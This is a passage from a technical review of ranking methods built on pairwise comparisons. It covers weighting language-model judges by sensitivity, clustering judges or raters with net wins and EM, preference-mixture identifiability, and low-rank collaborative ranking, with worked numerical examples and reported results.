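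Jin and colleagues show that the problem is convex in the scores when the sensitivities are fixed, and in the sensitivities when the scores are fixed, but not in both at once. Their algorithm alternates between updating the scores and updating the sensitivities, and their proof that it converges to the right answer assumes that it starts close to that answer. JA-Ranking uses Adam, a standard gradient method, to update all the parameters at once, and re-centres after each step. It optimises the logarithms of the sensitivities, which keeps the sensitivities positive.

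### What one comparison is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely a comparison pins down the score gap $d$ between two items. Changing $d$ slightly changes the probability $p=\sigma(\gamma_k d)$ at the rate $\gamma_k p(1-p)$. Squaring this rate and dividing by the variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, gives

$$I_k(d)=\gamma_k^2\,p(1-p)$$

At a gap of 0.5, the Fisher information from one comparison is $12.33\times0.126=1.55$ for the Kimi judge and $0.0021\times0.25=0.00053$ for the DeepSeek judge. If the sensitivities are treated as known, one comparison by the Kimi judge gives as much information about the gap as about 2,900 by the DeepSeek judge.

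The ratio depends on the gap. At a gap of 1.5, the Kimi judge picks the better item more than 99% of the time, so its choice is almost certain in advance and provides little information, and its advantage falls to about 120 to 1. If sharp judges are expensive, it makes sense to save them for close pairs.

### Confidence intervals

To get confidence intervals, Xu and colleagues combine the information about all the scores and sensitivities in one matrix and invert it. This gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and after $T$ comparisons the 95% interval for item $i$ is

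$$\hat s_i\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat\Sigma_{ii}/T}$$

The same matrix gives intervals for the difference between two scores, which leaderboard readers usually want. The theory assumes that every judge has some chance of comparing every pair, and that the judges' errors are independent given the scores and sensitivities. Kohli's nine judges shared many errors, which would violate the second assumption, so the intervals for such a panel would be too narrow.

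Simulations tested the intervals on panels ranging from five judges and 10 items to 20 judges and 100 items, with 500 datasets for each sample size. Unlike the pooled intervals, JA-Ranking's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time at every sample size. The simulated judges followed the model exactly, so these results check the mathematics but don't show whether real judges behave this way.

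It's easy to overread the failure of the pooled intervals. If all judges share an order and compare every pair equally often, a better item still wins more of the pooled comparisons, so with enough data the pooled ranking is correct. What pooling distorts is the gaps. With two judges whose sensitivities are 0.25 and 4, a true gap of 0.2 looks like 0.41 in the pooled win rate for that pair, while a true gap of 1 looks like 1.22. The intervals therefore close in on the wrong numbers even though the order is right. (The order can also go wrong if sharp and dull judges compare different pairs.)

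On about 36,000 real comparisons of 45 language models by 18 judges, Xu and colleagues report that weighting made the intervals 13.5% narrower on average. The average widths they print, 0.185 with weighting and 0.211 without, differ by about 12%. The bigger problem is that the two sets of scores are on different scales. The weighted scores run from −1.09 to 0.75 and the unweighted ones from −1.26 to 0.95. Relative to these ranges, the weighted intervals are slightly wider, at 10.1% against 9.5%.

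Weighting probably did make the scores in the middle of the table more precise. The weighted intervals there are about 0.13 wide, compared with about 0.20 for the unweighted ones, which is a bigger reduction than the difference in scale explains. For the top model, the weighted interval is about 0.30 wide, while the unweighted intervals are about 0.2 everywhere. The likely reason is uncertainty about the overall scale, which stretches all the scores together, so it affects the extreme scores most and can't change the order. A better test would compare the intervals for score differences with the size of those differences.

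### Does weighting improve real rankings?

With this much data, weighting barely changed the ranking. No model moved more than four places, and the Spearman correlation between the weighted and unweighted rankings was 0.995 (1 would mean the same order).

Weighting matters more when the panel is poor. Xu and colleagues assembled a panel of six judges they considered weaker and two they considered stronger, and fitted both models to the same comparisons. The Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from the full data was 0.832 without weights and 0.921 with them. The two judges chosen in advance as strong received the highest sensitivities, 3.511 and 2.914, but Qwen3-235B, one of the judges considered weaker, was almost as high at 2.844.

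The reference ranking is JA-Ranking's own fit to the full data, which seems to give the weighted model an unfair advantage. I doubt this explains much of the gain if the full data are the 45-model comparisons, as they appear to be, because an unweighted fit would have produced almost the same ranking.

The experiment shows that weighting lets a weak panel recover more of the full panel's conclusions, though it can't establish whether those conclusions were right.

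The comparison with human voters is more independent. Ten language-model judges ranked 20 older chatbots from Chatbot Arena, and weighting the judges raised the correlation with the ranking from human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. Both figures are high, and the difference comes from a few models moving a few places. The most visible change moved GPT-4 from third to first, but its weighted score was 0.728 against 0.725 for Claude-v1. Each score has an interval about 0.4 wide, so the top two are effectively tied.

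A judge's sensitivity also varies between datasets. Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.80 on UltraFeedback, while Mixtral's fell from 0.79 to 0.12. Most judges varied less. Model size is a poor predictor of sensitivity. On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a sensitivity of 1.80, while the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air had only 0.57. Estimating sensitivities separately for each dataset is therefore safer than reusing estimates from another.

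### BT-sigma: using probabilities instead of verdicts

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that a language-model judge assigns to each answer instead of the judge's verdict, which does not show how close the decision was. It averages the probabilities over both orders of presentation and treats 0.7 as seven tenths of a win. Its method, BT-sigma, divides the score gap by a number for each judge, which is the inverse of the judge's sensitivity.

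Without the judge-specific number, fitting all the probabilities together is the same as fitting their average across judges. Qian and colleagues compared BT-sigma with this averaged fit, using eight small language models to judge article summaries (SummEval) and chatbot replies (Topical-Chat). BT-sigma agreed better with human ratings on six of the eight qualities they tested, such as coherence and fluency. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities in each dataset.

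| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities, all judges | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.598 |
| BT-sigma with verdicts only | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, verdicts only | 0.500 | 0.637 |

The verdict-only version uses the same formula as JA-Ranking. It did worse than the version with probabilities on summaries and about as well on chatbot replies, where the judges' probabilities were less consistent. In the last row, the best single judge matched the weighted panel on one dataset and beat it on the other, which weakens the case for the whole approach. However, an analyst without human ratings wouldn't know for certain which judge was best.

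The estimated sensitivities correlated with each judge's agreement with humans at 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. They correlated more strongly, at 0.90 and 0.93, with how rarely a judge made circular choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Sensitivity mostly measures consistency, so a judge with high sensitivity can still be wrong.

### Two sharp judges with opposite orders

Suppose two judges compare A and B many times. One prefers A 88% of the time and the other prefers B 88% of the time. They are equally sharp, but a model with positive sensitivities cannot represent both. The best fit matches one judge and pushes the other's sensitivity towards zero, so the model predicts that the second judge chooses each option about half the time. Ranking A first and ranking B first fit the data equally well.

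The negative sensitivities of Jin and colleagues would fit both judges exactly, but only by treating one of them as an adversary whose every preference is the reverse of the truth. We still couldn't tell from the data which one. Most disagreement is also only partial. For example, the coding expert and the two generalists all ranked the unfinished answer C below B but disagreed about A and B.

Fitting the sensitivity-only model to that example, with equal and unlimited comparisons from each judge, gives the expert a sensitivity of about 0.8 and each generalist about 1.1. The broken answer B still ranks first, and the one judge who noticed the bug now has the least weight. The fitted model also underestimates the expert's chance of preferring A to B, predicting 30% when the true figure is 62%.

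A low sensitivity can therefore mean that a judge is guessing or that it disagrees with the panel. The judge's counts help distinguish the two, because a guesser's results are near 50% on every pair, while a dissenter's are lopsided in the opposite direction from the panel's. Changing the weights cannot accommodate the dissenter, because a positive sensitivity never reverses an order.

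## Sorting judges into groups with shared preferences

The simplest way to represent two judges with opposite preferences is to give each one their own scores. A cluster model extends this to larger panels by giving each group of judges one set of scores:

$$S_{ki}=s_i^{(g_k)}$$

Here $g_k$ is judge $k$'s group. In the coding example, putting the expert in one group and the two generalists in another reproduces the score matrix exactly, including the expert's preference for the working answer.

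The analyst usually has to discover the groups from the comparisons. This is difficult when each judge makes only a few, because two judges with the same tastes may never have compared the same pair. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) developed a method for this case in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* and proved how much data it needs. They had online shops and search engines in mind, where buying one product after looking at another counts as a comparison.

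### Net wins

One way to record a judge's choices is a list with an entry for every pair of items: 1 if the judge preferred the first item, −1 if the judge preferred the second, and 0 if the judge never compared them. With 20 items the list has 190 entries, most of which may be zero. Wu and colleagues replace it with a net-win vector, which has one entry per item. The entry is the number of comparisons the item won minus the number it lost, according to that judge. (They also divide by the square root of the number of items, which makes no difference to the grouping.)

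Suppose three judges each compare two pairs of items:

| | Choices | Net wins for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Judge P | A over C, B over D | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Judge Q | A over D, B over C | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Judge R | D over A, C over B | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

P and Q both favour A and B, while R favours C and D. But P has no pair in common with Q or R, so the squared distance from P's list to each of theirs is 4. The lists therefore don't show that P is more like Q than like R. The net-win vectors do, because P's is identical to Q's and the opposite of R's.

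Real cases are less tidy, but the same thing happens on average. When two scores are close, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, so the expected result of a comparison is roughly proportional to the score difference. With 20 items, 19 centred scores therefore determine nearly all of the pattern in the 190 expected results. Net wins keep the part of the data that 19 such numbers can explain, which amounts to projecting the list onto a 19-dimensional subspace. Chance errors are spread over all 190 entries with no such pattern, so this projection removes about nine tenths of their variance.

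The linear approximation fails for judges who always pick the higher-scoring item, but Wu and colleagues show that with many items the projection still keeps two thirds of the squared length of the expected results.

Methods that group judges by items' net wins assume that each judge compares a random selection of pairs. If some judges saw item A only against weak items and others saw it only against strong ones, A's net wins would differ between them even if they all had the same tastes. The methods might then group judges by which pairs they compared.

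### From net wins to groups

The full method has five steps:

1. Draw two random samples of the comparisons, each with about half of the data. One is for finding the groups and the other for estimating the scores, so that the same lucky results do not influence both.
2. Compute each judge's net-win vector from one sample, and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix.
3. Replace this matrix with the closest matrix of rank $G$, where $G$ is the number of groups. Judges in the same group have the same expected net wins, so without noise the matrix would have only $G$ different rows and a rank of at most $G$. This step, which gives spectral clustering its name, removes more of the noise.
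4. Put judges with similar rows in the same group. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues used K-means, which assigns each judge to the nearest of $G$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its judges, and repeats.
5. Fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons in the other sample.

For $K$ judges and $N$ items, with groups of equal size, the number of comparisons that the method needs from each group is on the order of

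$$G\,\max(N,K)\,\log N\,(\log K)^2$$

With that much data, the method misplaces at most a fraction $1/\log K$ of the judges in each group, which is 14% for 1,200 judges and still 7% for a million. The error that misplaced judges add to a group's scores is at most proportional to their share of the group.

When there are few groups, this is close to the fewest comparisons any method could use. Even an analyst who knew the groups would need on the order of $N$ comparisons per group, and every judge has to make at least one. But the requirement rises quickly with the number of groups. If there are about as many judges as items, doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples the number of comparisons each judge must make.

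The constants in the proof are also very large. For 1,200 judges, 1,200 items and two groups, the guarantee applies only if each judge makes about 365,000 comparisons, half of all possible pairs. The theorem therefore indicates how the required number of comparisons grows, but the evidence that the method works with fewer comes from simulations.

In one simulation, again with 1,200 judges and 1,200 items, Wu and colleagues looked for the fewest comparisons per judge that kept the average share of misplaced judges below 5%. Clustering the net wins took far fewer comparisons than spectral clustering of the full lists, and the rank-reduction step lowered the number further. K-means on the full lists never came close to finding the groups. The simulated judges belonged to distinct groups by design, so the result isn't evidence that real judges do.

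### Fitting groups and scores together

Wu and colleagues assign judges to groups before estimating any scores. Expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates the groups and scores together, and allows a judge's group to remain uncertain. It starts with a guess at each group's scores, then alternates between two steps.

The expectation step calculates how likely each judge is to belong to each group. If $L_{kg}$ is the probability of all of judge $k$'s choices under the scores of group $g$, and $\omega_g$ is the estimated share of judges in that group, then judge $k$ belongs to group $g$ with probability

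$$q_{kg}=\frac{\omega_g L_{kg}}{\sum_h \omega_h L_{kh}}$$

The maximisation step refits each group's scores to all judges' comparisons, weighting judge $k$'s choices by $q_{kg}$. It also sets each group's share to the average of its membership probabilities.

Suppose the current scores give A a 73% chance of beating B in one group and a 27% chance in the other, and the groups are equally large. A judge who prefers A in three of four comparisons belongs to the pro-A group with probability 0.88, so that judge's choices count with weight 0.88 in that group and 0.12 in the other. If the judge prefers A in seven of ten comparisons, the probability rises to 0.98. With hundreds of comparisons per judge, the memberships usually become nearly certain.

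Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but EM can stop at a solution that is not the best. Analysts therefore usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

### Training language models for groups of raters

Developers can use the same procedure to train a separate language model for each group of raters. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used EM to learn several reward models, which score responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) removed the need for reward models. Its method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the comparisons and scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. EM-DPO starts with one copy of the language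 model per group, and each copy learns most from the raters who probably belong to its group.

EM-DPO was tested on 1,500 simulated raters from four countries, each answering 32 questions in line with real national polls. The table gives the share of test comparisons in which the trained model favoured the rater's preferred answer. For methods with several models, it uses the model that best matches each country.

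| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate models, countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO did better than a single model for Britain and Pakistan and worse for Indonesia and Mexico, averaging 73.5% compared with 73.0%. Even knowing each rater's country raised the average only to 74.0%, so grouping raters could improve this measure very little. EM-DPO had a clearer advantage in how strongly its models favoured the preferred answers, with an average margin about a third larger than the single model's.

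A developer who can release only one model still has to combine the groups. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by minimising the largest regret of any group, where a group's regret is how much worse it fares with the combined model than with its own. On the polling data, their method's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training on everyone's comparisons.

The evidence from real raters is weaker. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two groups. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three were barely better than chance, so the result is little evidence either way about whether these raters form groups.

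If a group temporarily has only a few members, its model can overfit to their choices, which makes the next round of assignments unreliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, address this with a "leaky" version of EM that assigns each person to their most likely group but also gives their ratings a small weight in all the others. In simulations of walking robots, where people rated single movements as good or bad, their full method recovered the groups more accurately than the alternatives they tested.

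### What single comparisons cannot reveal

Grouping judges requires several choices from each one. Suppose half of a large pool of judges prefer A to B 90% of the time, and the other half prefer A 10% of the time. If each judge makes one anonymous comparison, A wins $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=50\%$ of the comparisons. A would also win 50% if no judge had a preference, so these data cannot distinguish the two cases, however many judges take part.

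Asking each rater about the same pair twice distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. A rater from either half of the divided population gives the same answer both times with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, compared with 0.5 for an indifferent rater. With 30 raters, we would expect about 25 to repeat their answer in the divided population and 15 in the indifferent one.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. Record a preference for A as 1 and a preference for B as −1, and take each rater's average answer over many repetitions. Let $\tau$ be the variance of these averages between raters. Then

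$$P(\text{two raters disagree})-P(\text{one rater disagrees with themselves})=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the example, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, so $\tau=0.64$. Two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time, and one rater's two answers disagree 18% of the time. The difference is 32 percentage points, or half of $\tau$.

An even split can also mean that people saw no difference between the answers but had to pick one. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting raters abstain or declare a tie distinguishes these people from inconsistent raters, because it directly measures how often raters have no preference. Repeating the question does not distinguish the two groups.

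The formula assumes that a rater's two judgments are independent given that rater's tastes. A person who remembers the first judgment may repeat it. If a language model is set to return the same verdict every time, varying the wording or the order of the answers is better than repeating an identical prompt.

### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

The same ambiguity can affect a whole ranking. If judges in group $g$ make up a share $\omega_g$ of the population, anonymous comparisons follow a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

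$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_g\omega_g\,\sigma\big(s_i^{(g)}-s_j^{(g)}\big)$$

Suppose half the population has scores $s$ and the other half has scores $-s$. Because $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)=1$, every item beats every other 50% of the time. The data would look the same whether the two groups disagreed slightly or strongly about every item. Chidambaram and colleagues use this case to prove that one comparison per person cannot in general identify the preferences in a population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives the related result that a standard class of estimators cannot in general recover how much people's preferences vary, even from unlimited anonymous data.

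Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models with at least five items is generically identifiable. This means that, for all but a vanishingly small set of parameter values, the win probabilities determine both sets of scores and the size of each group, though not which group comes first. Equal-sized groups whose scores are exact mirror images are among the exceptions.

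Counting equations and unknowns suggests why five items are enough. With two groups and $N$ items, there are $2(N-1)$ unknown scores and one unknown share, and the data provide $N(N-1)/2$ win probabilities, each giving one equation. Four items give six equations for seven unknowns, while five items give ten equations for nine.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials. They used computer algebra to check one example with five items and found only two solutions, the true one and that one with the groups swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends this result to almost all other parameter values, and adding items one at a time extends it beyond five items. They left mixtures of three or more groups as an open problem. Fang and colleagues still described these mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze"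 in their 2026 survey.

Generic identifiability assumes unlimited data, so it can help little in practice. Suppose 55% of people give A, B and C the scores 1, 0 and −1, and the other 45% give them −1, 0 and 1. The table compares this population with one in which everybody has nearly the same weak preferences.

| | Two opposed groups | One group, scores 0.08 apart |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 52.3% | 52.0% |
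| B beats C | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| A beats C | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| Same person repeats their choice between A and C | 79% | 50% |

Distinguishing these populations by their win rates would take tens of thousands of comparisons of each pair. It would also require each group to follow the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly, since a departure of 0.3 percentage points could be mistaken for a second group. Repeated choices from a few dozen people would be enough to tell the populations apart.

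If each person can answer only once, asking for a favourite among three options helps reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons can hide. Suppose one half of a population gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0 and −1, the other half gives them −1, 0 and 1, and each person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Every pairwise comparison is evenly split, as it would be if everyone were indifferent, but B is the favourite only 24% of the time instead of a third. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem by Fox and others, which shows that such choices can identify the full distribution of preferences if the options vary enough. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which people's scores follow a normal distribution.

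Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated people of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. When each person made one choice between two options, EM-DPO's accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% for the opposite types. With three options, it was 58.4% for both. Models trained with known types reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option closed only a small part of the gap.

These problems mainly concern large crowds. A panel of language-model judges usually has a few named members who each make hundreds of comparisons. If each judge's comparison graph is connected, the data determine each judge's scores separately, and judges in the same group will have matching rows of scores. An analyst who wants only a population's average preference may not need to find groups, since the Sign Estimator of Aouad and colleagues works without them when tastes are symmetric.

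### When groups describe a panel well

Groups are most plausible when judges differ in some discrete way, for example when half of a panel has instructions to reward correct code and the other half to reward clear explanations. Groups are also useful when many judges make too few comparisons to estimate a separate ranking for each, or when the decision requires a small number of versions. Kim and colleagues let the organisation deploying the robots choose the number of groups, because it has to test every version before release.

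Clustering adds little when the panel is very small. Dividing three judges into two groups leaves one judge alone, and that judge's "group" ranking is just a separate fit. Wu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help at this size either, since for ten judges it allows 43% of members to be misplaced. Showing the judges' individual rankings side by side is usually clearer.

The number of groups is rarely known in advance. Wu and colleagues suggest fitting the model with one group, then two, then three and so on, and choosing the fit whose estimated scores differ least from those of the fit with one fewer group. They tested this on 120 simulated judges, who were divided into one, two, four or eight groups and each made about 360 comparisons. Using too few groups caused large errors because it merged judges with different tastes. One or two extra groups did little harm, but many extra groups made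 the scores noisy. With real data, it also helps to check whether adding groups improves predictions of comparisons left out of the fit.

A clustering algorithm will return groups even if none exist. Suppose judges differ only in how much they favour long answers, and their preferences are spread evenly from no effect to a strong one. Splitting them at the midpoint accounts for 75% of the variance between them, which could look like good evidence for two types. But two judges just on either side of the split have almost identical preferences, and the model gives them different rankings of the answers.

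In the invented score matrix, judges 1 and 2 rank the items in the same order, while judges 3 and 4 also favour length. K-means with two groups, applied to the four judges' scores, puts judge 2 alone and the other three together, even though judge 2 agrees with judge 1 on the order and the other three do not all agree with each other.

Net wins work better here because a judge cannot give an item more wins than it has comparisons, however sharp the judge is. If every judge compares every pair equally often, clustering their expected net wins puts judges 1 and 2 in one group and judges 3 and 4 in the other. Judge 4 is still a poor fit, because it has no preference between A and B but its group's shared scores predict it will choose B about 62% of the time. A low-rank model, which includes the cluster model as a special case, can represent judge 4 exactly by giving it half of judge 3's preference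 for length.

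## Fitting a low-rank matrix of individual preferences

A low-rank model gives each judge their own row of scores but builds every row from the same few patterns. With $r$ patterns,

$$S_{ki}=u_{k1}v_{i1}+u_{k2}v_{i2}+\dots+u_{kr}v_{ir}$$

Here $v_{i1}$ is item $i$'s value in the first pattern, and $u_{k1}$ is the weight that judge $k$ gives to that pattern. In matrix form, $S=UV^\top$, where $U$ holds the judges' weights and $V$ holds the patterns.

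Researchers developed this model for online shops and film sites, where many thousands of people have each compared only a few items. They call the task collaborative ranking because it uses information from other people to fill the gaps in one person's preferences.

Suppose the other judges' comparisons have already revealed the two patterns in the invented score matrix, (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and the length pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1). Judge 4 has compared A with B many times, choosing each equally often, and B with C many times, choosing B 88% of the time. If judge 4's weights on the two patterns are $a$ and $b$, the lead of A over B is $a-2b=0$ and the lead of B over C is $a+2b=2$. So $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, which gives judge 4 the row (1, 1, −1, −1). This row includes a score for D, which judge 4 has never seen and which a fit to judge 4's comparisons alone could not score.

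The prediction depends on the low-rank assumption being correct. If judge 4 dislikes D for a reason that neither pattern captures, the model will still give D a score of −1, and nothing in judge 4's data will contradict it.

### Clusters as a special case

A cluster model is a low-rank model in which each judge has a weight of 1 on one pattern and 0 on the others. In the coding example, the patterns are the expert's scores, (1, 0.5, −1.5), and the generalists' scores, (−0.5, 1.25, −0.75). The expert has weights (1, 0), and each generalist has weights (0, 1). *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about mixtures of ranking models, where $r$ types of people produce a matrix of rank at most $r$.

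Taking the rows of judges 1 and 3 as the two patterns in the invented matrix shows what the cluster model leaves out:

| | Weight on judge 1's row | Weight on judge 3's row | Possible in a cluster model with these groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 0 | No, too sharp |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Judge 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, between the groups |

Low rank allows all four, because the weights can be any numbers, including negative ones.

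### The nuclear norm

Fitting the model by finding the most probable rank-$r$ score matrix is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The usual approach is to replace the rank with the nuclear norm.

A matrix's singular values measure how much each of a set of perpendicular patterns contributes to it. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The invented matrix has singular values of 5.53, 1.84, 0 and 0, so its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 7.38. In a real fit, chance errors would make the third value positive too, raising the rank to 3. The fourth would stay at zero because every row is centred.

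Instead of limiting the rank, the analyst adds the nuclear norm to the fit as a penalty:

$$\min_S\;-\ell(S)+\lambda\lVert S\rVert_*\qquad\text{with every row of }S\text{ adding up to zero}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $\lVert S\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem is now convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

The nuclear norm penalty favours low rank because it adds up the singular values without squaring them. Matrices with singular values (5, 0) and (4, 3) have the same Frobenius norm, since the squares add up to 25 in both cases. But their nuclear norms are 5 and 7, so the penalty is lower for the rank-one matrix.

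Negahban and colleagues fit the model by repeating two steps. The first adjusts the scores to improve the likelihood. The second subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets any negative result to zero. For example, subtracting 0.5 from singular values of 5.6, 1.9 and 0.4 gives 5.1, 1.4 and 0, which removes the smallest pattern, which was probably noise.

The penalty also shrinks the real patterns, the largest by 9% and the second by 26%. If the largest pattern is what the judges agree on and the second is what they disagree about, the penalty makes the judges look more alike than they are. An analyst who cares about the disagreement can use the penalised fit to choose the rank and then refit at that rank without the penalty.

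### How many comparisons each person has to make

Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, gave the first theoretical guarantee for this kind of fit. In their setting, each comparison involves a random person and a random pair of items, and each person follows a Bradley–Terry model. The squared error of the estimated scores is then at most on the order of

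$$\frac{r\,d\log d}{n}$$

for $n$ comparisons in total, where $d$ is the average of the number of people and the number of items. In simulations with 100 to 250 people, as many items and four patterns, the error curves for the different sizes nearly coincided once Lu and Negahban divided the sample size by $r\,d\log d$.

Collaborative ranking therefore needs about as many comparisons as ordinary matrix completion needs ratings, even though each comparison gives only the sign of a noisy difference between two scores.

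The guarantee excludes "spiky" matrices, in which a few entries are much larger than the rest. Lu and Negahban give the example of a matrix of zeros except for one +1 and one −1 in a single row. It has rank one, but random comparisons would almost never involve that person and those two items. Other people's choices can't be used to estimate that row, because low rank helps only when several people share a pattern.

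Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, study how well the fit predicts choices, instead of how close it comes to the true scores. They assume that a random process selects which comparisons each person makes, and that no combination of person and item appears much more often than the others. For $K$ people and $N$ items, the loss on new comparisons exceeds the best achievable loss by at most about

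$$\sqrt{\frac{r(K+N)}{m}}\;\log(K+N)$$

where $m$ is the expected number of comparisons. There is also a constant factor, which depends on the size of the largest score. To make this error small, $m$ has to be well above $r(K+N)$ times the squared logarithm. Dividing by $K$ gives the requirement for each person:

$$r\left(1+\frac{N}{K}\right)\quad\text{comparisons, up to logarithms}$$

The term $r$ counts each person's weights, which only that person's comparisons can determine. The term $rN/K$ is each person's share of the $rN$ numbers in the patterns, which everyone's comparisons help estimate. With two patterns and 1,000 items, the formula gives 202 comparisons per person for ten people, 4 for a thousand people, and just over 2 for a hundred thousand. Ranking 1,000 items separately for each person would take at least 999 comparisons from each.

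However, the factors omitted by "up to logarithms" can be large. Netflix's ratings cover about 480,000 people and 17,000 films, and for a matrix of that size the squared logarithm is about 170.

This kind of guarantee gives an amount of data that is enough for one method. Park and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can succeed with far less. For any method, regardless of computing time, there is a score matrix on which its error is at least a constant times $\sqrt{r(K+N)/m}$, with probability at least one half. Replacing the rank with the nuclear norm therefore weakens the guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor. A method could still do better on matrices with extra structure.

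Clusters are one such structure, but the guarantee for Wu and colleagues' clustering method requires a total number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of groups, whereas the requirement of Park and colleagues grows in proportion to the rank. Wu and colleagues aim to identify each judge's group, while Park and colleagues aim only to predict choices.

*Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2018) extends the theory to people who each rank $k$ randomly chosen items. The total number of ranked positions, $kK$, has to be on the order of $r(K+N)$, again up to logarithms, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. The result also covers matrices that are only approximately low-rank, where the error has one part from estimating the $r$ largest patterns and another from ignoring the rest.

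An analyst can't use any of these results to decide how much data to collect, because the constants are far too pessimistic. The error bound of Oh and colleagues contains the factor $e^{6\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the range of the scores. At $\alpha = 5$, which they used in simulations, this factor is about ten trillion, but the actual errors grew at most in proportion to $\alpha$. The errors also barely changed when Oh and colleagues varied the penalty $\lambda$ over a 256-fold range, which is reassuring because $\lambda$ is hard to set in advance.

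### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Negahban and colleagues compared four designs with 300 people and 300 items. The first made every pair equally likely. The second, a star, paired every other item with one central item. The third, a line, paired each item only with its neighbours. The fourth divided the items into two groups and included every pair within each group but only one pair connecting them.

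When the scores had the same distribution throughout, the comparison design made little difference. When the average score differed between the two halves of the items, the line and the two-group design gave much larger errors, because they estimate the difference between the halves through a long chain of comparisons or a single pair. In their theory, the full design is best and the star, which compares every item with one reference item, is close behind, so the star is a reasonable way to use fewer comparisons.

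A low-rank model can use people's preferences within one group of items to help estimate their preferences within another, even if nobody compares items across the groups. For example, someone's taste in cars may help to predict their taste in phones, although a shopper would not compare a car with a phone. In a simulation with 360 people, 360 items and 16,384 comparisons, Negahban and colleagues divided the items into groups and allowed comparisons only within each group. As the number of groups grew, the error stayed roughly constant when they fitted all the groups together but rose when they fitted each group separately. The joint fit still cannot determine whether a person would prefer a given car to a given phone, because it centres the scores within each group.

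### AltSVM

The nuclear-norm fit works with the whole score matrix, which has about 8 billion entries for Netflix's ratings. Storing ten patterns and their weights takes 5 million numbers. Park and colleagues therefore developed a faster method, AltSVM, which stores only $U$ and $V$.

AltSVM also replaces the Bradley–Terry likelihood with the loss of a support vector machine, a standard classification method. The loss is zero if the preferred item leads by at least 1, and otherwise it is the square of the shortfall. A lead of 0.4 costs 0.36, and a deficit of 1 costs 4. The method alternates between two steps:

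1. Hold everyone's weights fixed and refit the patterns to all the comparisons.
2. Hold the patterns fixed and refit each person's weights to that person's comparisons.

The second step treats each person independently, so several processors can share the work. Park and colleagues' software runs both steps in parallel, and in one test, using 16 processor cores cut the running time from 963 seconds to 111. However, the problem is no longer convex, so the method may miss the best solution.

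To test AltSVM, Park and colleagues turned film ratings into comparisons by assuming that people prefer the films they rated higher. The table compares AltSVM with a single ranking for everyone, which they fitted by giving every person the same weights. The figures are NDCG@10, which measures how close a predicted top ten comes to the best possible one and counts the highest places most. A perfect score is 1.

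| Dataset | Method | 20 ratings per person | 50 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | AltSVM | 0.731 | 0.771 | 0.790 |
| | Single ranking | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| MovieLens 10M | AltSVM | 0.706 | 0.751 | 0.769 |
| | Single ranking | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
| Netflix | AltSVM | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| | Single ranking | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.766 |

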